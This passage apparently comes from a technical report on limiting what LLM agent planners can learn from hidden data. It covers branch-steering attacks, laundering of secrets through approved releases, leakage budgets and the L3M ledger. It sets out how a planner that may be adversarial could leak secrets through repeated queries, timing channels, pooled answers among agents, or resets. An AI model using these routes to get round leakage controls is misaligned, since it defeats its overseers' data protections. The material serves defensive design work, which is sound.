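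A planner that can't see the run may still get information about it from requests for new plans. If the application requests another plan after each failure, up to five plans in total, the number of requests carries up to 2.3 bits. Foerster and colleagues generate each plan without reference to earlier failures, so the application could request all five at the start, and the requests would then reveal nothing about the run. On the 60 tasks, the first plan worked 41.7% of the time, and at least one of five worked 65.0% of the time. Those attempts were separate benchmark runs, though. At the institute, a plan that failed halfway might already have placed an order, so trying the next one could buy the material twice.

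Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to the same tasks, with a planner that is queried at every step but sees only redacted results. It solved 33.3% of the tasks at the first attempt and 66.7% within five, so the extra feedback brought little or no benefit. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while planning once, which gives the planner less information, used 1.88 times as many.

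### Branch steering

If hidden data determines which branch of a plan the agent follows, anyone who can change that data can influence what the agent does. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The vision model reports a cookie notice, so the agent follows the branch for dismissing one and clicks the advertisement. The attacker never gives the agent an instruction, and every action was already in the plan. At the institute, a supplier could write something in an order record that makes the quarantined model report an infeasible order as feasible, and the agent would then place the order.

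*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to fix the plan in advance. On the 74 attack cases that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent that plans as it goes and 89.5% of the time against one with a separate planner and a fixed plan. A fixed plan limits the attacker to the paths it contains, but a plan with dozens of branches usually contains a path the attacker can use.

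Their own system, COBRA, attaches constraints to each branch before the run begins, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send, and then checks every outgoing request against them. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on tasks without attacks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the constraints in force at that point. The result therefore doesn't cover false data that leads the agent into a branch where every action is allowed, for example one that places an infeasible order with an approved supplier.

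COBRA's constraints also don't reduce what the path reveals to a planner that can see it. Removing branches would reduce both the leak and the attacker's choices, but the plan would fail in the cases those branches were meant to handle.

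## Repeated declassification and leakage budgets

A plan with only one path can still reveal a lot if the planner runs it many times. One answer in the institute's schema for feasibility, delay and category carries at most 9 bits, but answers about 200 orders can carry up to 1,800 bits, even if the policy permits each one. A leakage budget caps the running total of released bits. With a budget of 64 bits, the application gives seven answers, which use 63 bits, and refuses the eighth.

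A label check can't limit the total information released, because it evaluates each release separately. The 200th nine-bit answer has the same label as the first, so a check that allows the first also allows the 200th. The policies Costa and colleagues use in FIDES concern only the latest action, although they note that the agent loop could also record past actions and check rules about the whole sequence. APPA has the same gap. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that approving one call gives later calls no extra permission, but 200 separately approved nine-bit answers still release 1,800 bits. APPA can already check a call against a running total of spending, so a designer could add a running total of released bits.

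### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) sort release policies by four questions: what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that answers only one of them usually leaves a way around it. In one of their examples, a shop may reveal four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase, but the policy doesn't determine who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can choose four new ones each time and learn all 16 in four purchases.

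| Question | A rule the institute might adopt | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| What | the planner may learn only feasibility, delay and category | it collects them for any number of orders |
| Who | only a purchasing officer may start a release | the officer releases a whole record |
| Where | all releases go through one function | the function releases whatever the planner passes to it |
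| When | the supplier's name becomes available after delivery | a planner that can mark orders as delivered gets the name early |

Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", because a budget in bits ignores which bits are released. They also point out that a policy can look narrow and still release everything. If the planner may repeatedly ask whether the approval limit equals an amount of its choice, it can eventually find the limit, so this policy can reveal as much as publishing the limit would, only more slowly. Some "when" policies only restrict how fast a secret can leak, for instance by requiring that an attacker can't learn all of it in a time that grows moderately with its length. Such a requirement gives little protection to a 16-bit approval limit.

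### Moving another secret into an approved release

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) address a more direct abuse. The programmer marks the expressions that a program may reveal, called escape hatches. The program satisfies delimited release if an observer sees the same result from any two starting memory states that agree on all public values and on the value of every escape hatch. The observer then learns nothing about the starting state beyond the public values and the values of the escape hatches.

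Suppose the institute approves releasing the average of ten hidden prices. A program could overwrite all ten with Acme's price and then compute the approved average, which would now be Acme's price. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack and give the same example with salaries. If Acme's and Borealis's original prices, $4,650 and $4,100, were swapped, the true average would stay the same, so their definition requires that the observer see no difference. The program violates it because its output would change from $4,650 to $4,100.

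A planner in a system like FIDES could launder Acme's price without changing any data, by passing the price's placeholder to an averaging tool ten times. If it could also edit order records, it might copy the supplier's placeholder into a delivery comment that the policy allows it to read. Sabelfeld and Myers prevent laundering by forbidding a program to change a variable before it releases an expression containing that variable. The institute could apply this rule with a release function that accepts only an order number and reads the fields from the purchasing system itself, provided the planner has no way to write to those fields.

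The rule also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose the policy allows a program to release a secret number, but the program overwrites the number with whether it is odd or even and releases only that. This reveals less than the policy permits, but the rule forbids it because the program changed the variable before releasing it.

Delimited release covers one run of a program, so it is weaker against a planner that makes repeated calls. Another example from Sabelfeld and Myers is an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase and, if so, deducts the price. The definition accepts a single purchase but rejects a program that loops through carefully chosen prices to read out the balance bit by bit. A planner can carry out that loop in its own reasoning, calling the single-purchase program repeatedly and choosing each price itself. Every run then satisfies the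 definition, because the price is a public input to that run.

The definition also treats an encoded value as equivalent to the original whenever the encoding can be reversed. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that may release a hash of a password, a scrambled version of fixed length. Under the definition, the program may then reveal the password itself if no other password has the same hash. This is about right for the institute's supplier. A planner with a list of 1,024 firms could hash every name and see which one matched, so releasing an ordinary hash of the name leaks the full 10 bits.

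The definition also doesn't require the release to happen at the marked place. A program can copy an approved value to the observer with an ordinary assignment and keep the marked release in a branch that never runs. If the institute's ledger counted only marked releases, it would miss the copy. Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* therefore combines the "what" and "where" questions in one policy.

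### When the planner triggers the release

Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001, addresses the "who" question. A system is robust if an active attacker, who can watch the system and change part of it, can't learn more than a passive attacker, who can only watch.

Costa and colleagues relate a version of their policy to this idea. In that version, a consequential call needs a trusted context but no check on who will receive the data, so any disclosure happens in a trusted context and they assume it was intentional. The institute can't assume this, because its planner may be the attacker. If it is, every choice it makes about a release counts as interference, including which order it asks about, how it words its question, the schema and the number of requests.

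The institute could satisfy robust declassification by taking all these choices away and having the application publish feasibility, delay and category for every open order each morning. An active planner would then learn no more than one that only reads the list. But with 200 open orders, the list can carry 1,800 bits, even if the planner needs only ten answers that day, which can carry 90 bits. Robustness limits the planner's control over the release, but as Sabelfeld and Sands explain, it allows any leak that the attacker can't affect.

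A later version, qualified robustness, allows the attacker some influence. The designers endorse certain inputs, meaning they accept them as trusted for a particular purpose, and the analysis assumes those inputs could have any value. The institute might endorse only the order number. The planner could then choose which order to ask about, so the institute would have to accept releasing the same three fields for any order.

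Endorsement needs care when the planner can refer to data that it can't read. *Security-Typed Languages* (Eilers, Matache and Rehman, 2019), lecture notes on a talk by Myers, describes a password checker that endorses the user's guess before comparing it with the stored password. An attacker could try to have the stored password itself passed in as the guess. The institute would have a similar problem if it approved a function that compares an order's supplier with a name from the planner. The planner could pass the placeholder for another order's supplier and find out whether the two orders have the same supplier. After enough comparisons, it could group all the orders by supplier, and a single leaked name would then identify the supplier for every order in that group. The function should therefore accept only names that the planner wrote out itself.

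### How losses add up

The safest way to combine releases is to count the possible combinations of answers. The total in bits is then at most the sum of the bits for each release, and often less. For example, suppose the planner sends eight queries, each checking whether the approval limit equals a different amount. At most one answer can be "yes", so there are nine possible outcomes, worth about 3.2 bits instead of 8.

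If the application repeats an answer from a stored copy, the planner learns nothing new, so the ledger can leave the repeat out of the leakage budget. If the application reads the record again, even an identical answer reveals that nothing relevant has changed, so the ledger should count it.

Adding up separately measured leaks is less safe than counting possible answers. Suppose the application tells the planner the sum of the approval limit and a random number, wrapping around to zero at 65,536, and the planner later reads the random number in a log file. Neither number alone reveals anything about the limit, but together they reveal all 16 bits. Counting possible answers would have caught this leak because it assigns 16 bits to each number. A designer who wants to count fewer bits for noisy answers must ensure that the noise in each one is independent of everything else the planner can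 read.

Under differential privacy, the ε values of noisy answers that depend on the same record add up. Ten counts over the same orders, each with ε at 0.5 and fresh noise, have a total ε of 5. If a planner initially assigns a 50% probability to the existence of a particular late order, the upper limit on that probability rises to 62% after one count and 99.3% after ten. If the ten counts cover ten separate months, each order affects only one count, so the total ε for any order stays at 0.5.

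For many small losses, a result called advanced composition gives a better total in return for a small allowance δ for outcomes that break the limit. A hundred counts with ε at 0.1 add up to 10 under the simple rule. With δ at one in a million, the total is

0.1 × √(2 × 100 × ln 1,000,000) + 100 × 0.1 × (*e*^0.1 − 1) ≈ 6.3.

The institute should record these losses separately from the main ledger, because ε limits what the planner learns about one record, while the bits in the ledger may concern a fact that spans many records.

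A total budget of 64 bits is small compared with a year's purchasing records, but it is more than twice the 26 bits in one order's supplier and approval limit. To protect those, the institute needs a smaller budget for each secret, perhaps 8 bits for the approval limit. If the application counts every answer in full against every secret it might depend on, one nine-bit answer exceeds that budget. But if the designers can show that delay and category never depend on the limit, only the feasibility bit counts against it, and the budget covers eight answers.

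### The ledger in L3M

Appendix C of *L3M* describes a ledger of this kind in some detail. L3M is software developed at Amazon for running agents, and it already limits how many model calls an agent may make. The information ledger is still a design, so the paper's experiments don't test it.

In the design, each piece of stored data has a kind, such as payroll. Whenever bytes of that kind enter an agent's state, through a file, a tool result or a message, the runtime adds their number to the agent's total for that kind, which never goes down. A separate gate compares the total with a limit, so a badly chosen limit doesn't make the count wrong.

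The bound follows from the data-processing inequality. The secret affects the agent's output only through the agent's state, so

*I*(secret; output) ≤ *I*(secret; state) ≤ 8 × (bytes of that kind read),

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. The agent can write as much as it likes afterwards without revealing more than it read. *L3M* charges at the moment of reading because, once a model has worked on the data, nobody can tell which parts of its output came from where.

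A second total counts the bytes that the agent sends after reading the data, and the leak can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. An agent that has read 64 secret bytes and sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes. The comparison has to use the totals because comparing each request separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, more than the agent read.

The institute cares about how much information enters the planner's state, which raw byte counts greatly overstate. The answer `{"feasible": true, "delay": 12, "category": "B"}` takes 48 bytes, or 384 bits, although the schema allows only 9 bits of information. Counted in raw bytes, a single answer would exceed a 64-bit budget. The design accepts any valid upper limit on the information in a message, so the ledger could record the answer as one of 512 options, which is log₂(512) = 9 bits. If it rounded each entry up to whole bytes,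 an answer would use 16 bits, and the budget would allow four answers instead of seven.

*L3M* also suggests deducting a message's compressed size from the leakage budget. This is risky if the planner can see its remaining budget, because the amount deducted depends on how well the hidden text compresses. Deducting a fixed amount based on the schema avoids this.

The bound holds only if every route into the agent's state passes through the meter. The design treats data from a source that matches no rule as non-public, which is a sensible default. But it doesn't meter inputs from the trusted system, including the clock, and a planner with a clock can measure how long hidden work takes. *L3M* excludes side channels from its threat model. For a related limit on messages between two agents, it requires fixed-length messages whose timing and number are either counted or ruled out.

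### Resets, copies and pooled answers

If the application starts a new 64-bit budget in every session, 29 sessions are enough to release 1,800 bits. The planner needs somewhere to keep the answers between sessions, such as a notes file or a store of earlier results like SPA's. In L3M's design, each stored file has a stamp that records how much secret information went into it, and when another agent reads the file, the system adds that amount to the agent's total. The stamp is tied to the file's exact contents, so if someone swaps the contents, the system adds the file's full size instead. When an agent rereads its own file, the system adds nothing, because the agent's total already includes everything in it. This only works if the total carries over from one session to the next.

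L3M can also rewind an agent to an earlier turn or fork a new agent from its history. Rewinding removes the later turns from the agent's history but doesn't recall messages it sent during them. If rewinding restored the budget, an agent could read a secret, send it to another agent, rewind and repeat. The total in Appendix C never decreases, which should prevent this if the implementation handles rewinds correctly. A fork inherits what the original agent had read, so it should also inherit the amount of budget already used.

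Copies that run at the same time need a common limit. For model calls, L3M lends child agents part of their parent's allowance, up to what the parent has left. The institute could lend out leakage in the same way, but splitting 64 bits equally among ten copies leaves each with 6.4, which isn't enough for even one nine-bit answer. A single budget shared by all the copies wastes less, but the application has to check what remains and subtract the bits for each answer in a single step, or two copies could both use the same last nine bits.

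Agents with separate tasks can also pool their answers. One could ask for the first eight binary digits of the approval limit and another for the last eight, without either exceeding an eight-bit budget. L3M's ledger handles this by counting messages between agents against the recipient's budget. If a child agent has read 40 secret bytes, 30 of them from its parent, and returns a 200-byte report, the ledger adds at most 10 bytes to the parent's total.

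That works for messages inside the system. If agents can also exchange notes in ways the application doesn't meter, the institute should treat them all as one reader and keep one account per secret. If the reader it worries about is the company that hosts the models, all the institute's agents on that company's servers should likewise share one account per secret, even if they never communicate.

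Retraining is another kind of reset. If a later version of the planner trains on old conversations, its weights may contain answers already counted against the earlier version's budget, while its own total starts at zero. The institute could keep those conversations out of the training data or carry the old total forward. Carrying it forward is enough only if the training data contains nothing secret beyond the metered answers. If the data includes the quarantined model's transcripts or the full error reports saved for staff, the new planner may have learned from the records themselves, and the old total doesn't measure how much.

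A ledger also underestimates leakage if it leaves out a channel. If it counts nine bits per answer, but each call can also reveal 3 bits through eight distinguishable durations, seven calls can leak 84 bits under a 64-bit budget. The institute could count 12 bits per call instead, which would limit the budget to five calls. The ledger also needs to count what is revealed by refused orders and by searches that show whether a record exists.

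### When the budget runs out

The application should check the budget before it reads the record and deduct a fixed amount for every answer. Refusals are then predictable and give the planner no new information. If the application deducted from the budget only after certain results, the timing of a refusal would be another leakage channel.

The simplest response to an empty budget is to stop and hand the remaining orders to a person, but a planner with 200 orders to schedule would then get answers about only seven. The institute could make the budget last longer by releasing less each time. If it released only the feasibility bit, 64 bits would cover 64 orders, though the planner would have to schedule experiments without delivery dates. An attacker could also exhaust the budget by planting text in a web page that causes the planner to waste its seven answers, so the institute may want to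 reserve part of the budget for urgent orders.

Refilling the budget declassifies more data, so the planner must not be able to do it. In L3M, no agent can grant itself authority, and a similar rule would fit here. APPA's call-by-call approvals are a good model for small exceptions, since they leave the general limit in place. But someone who receives many such requests may approve them out of habit. *L3M* cites a finding that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The approver should therefore see the ledger's record of the total released so far and the secrets it concerns. The planner's explanation isn't enough, because a reason written by a model can leave out where a value came from, as *L3M* warns in discussing its review process.

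Automatic refills turn a lifetime bound into a rate. A budget of 64 bits a month allows 84 answers a year, or 756 bits, and the total keeps growing for as long as the system runs. This is reasonable if the secrets expire at least as fast as the budget refills. The institute could reset the approval limit's account each quarter when it sets a new limit, provided the new one is hard to predict from the old one. If the limit usually rises by about 5%, a planner that has last quarter's limit already has most of the information about this quarter's, so the account shouldn't start again from zero.
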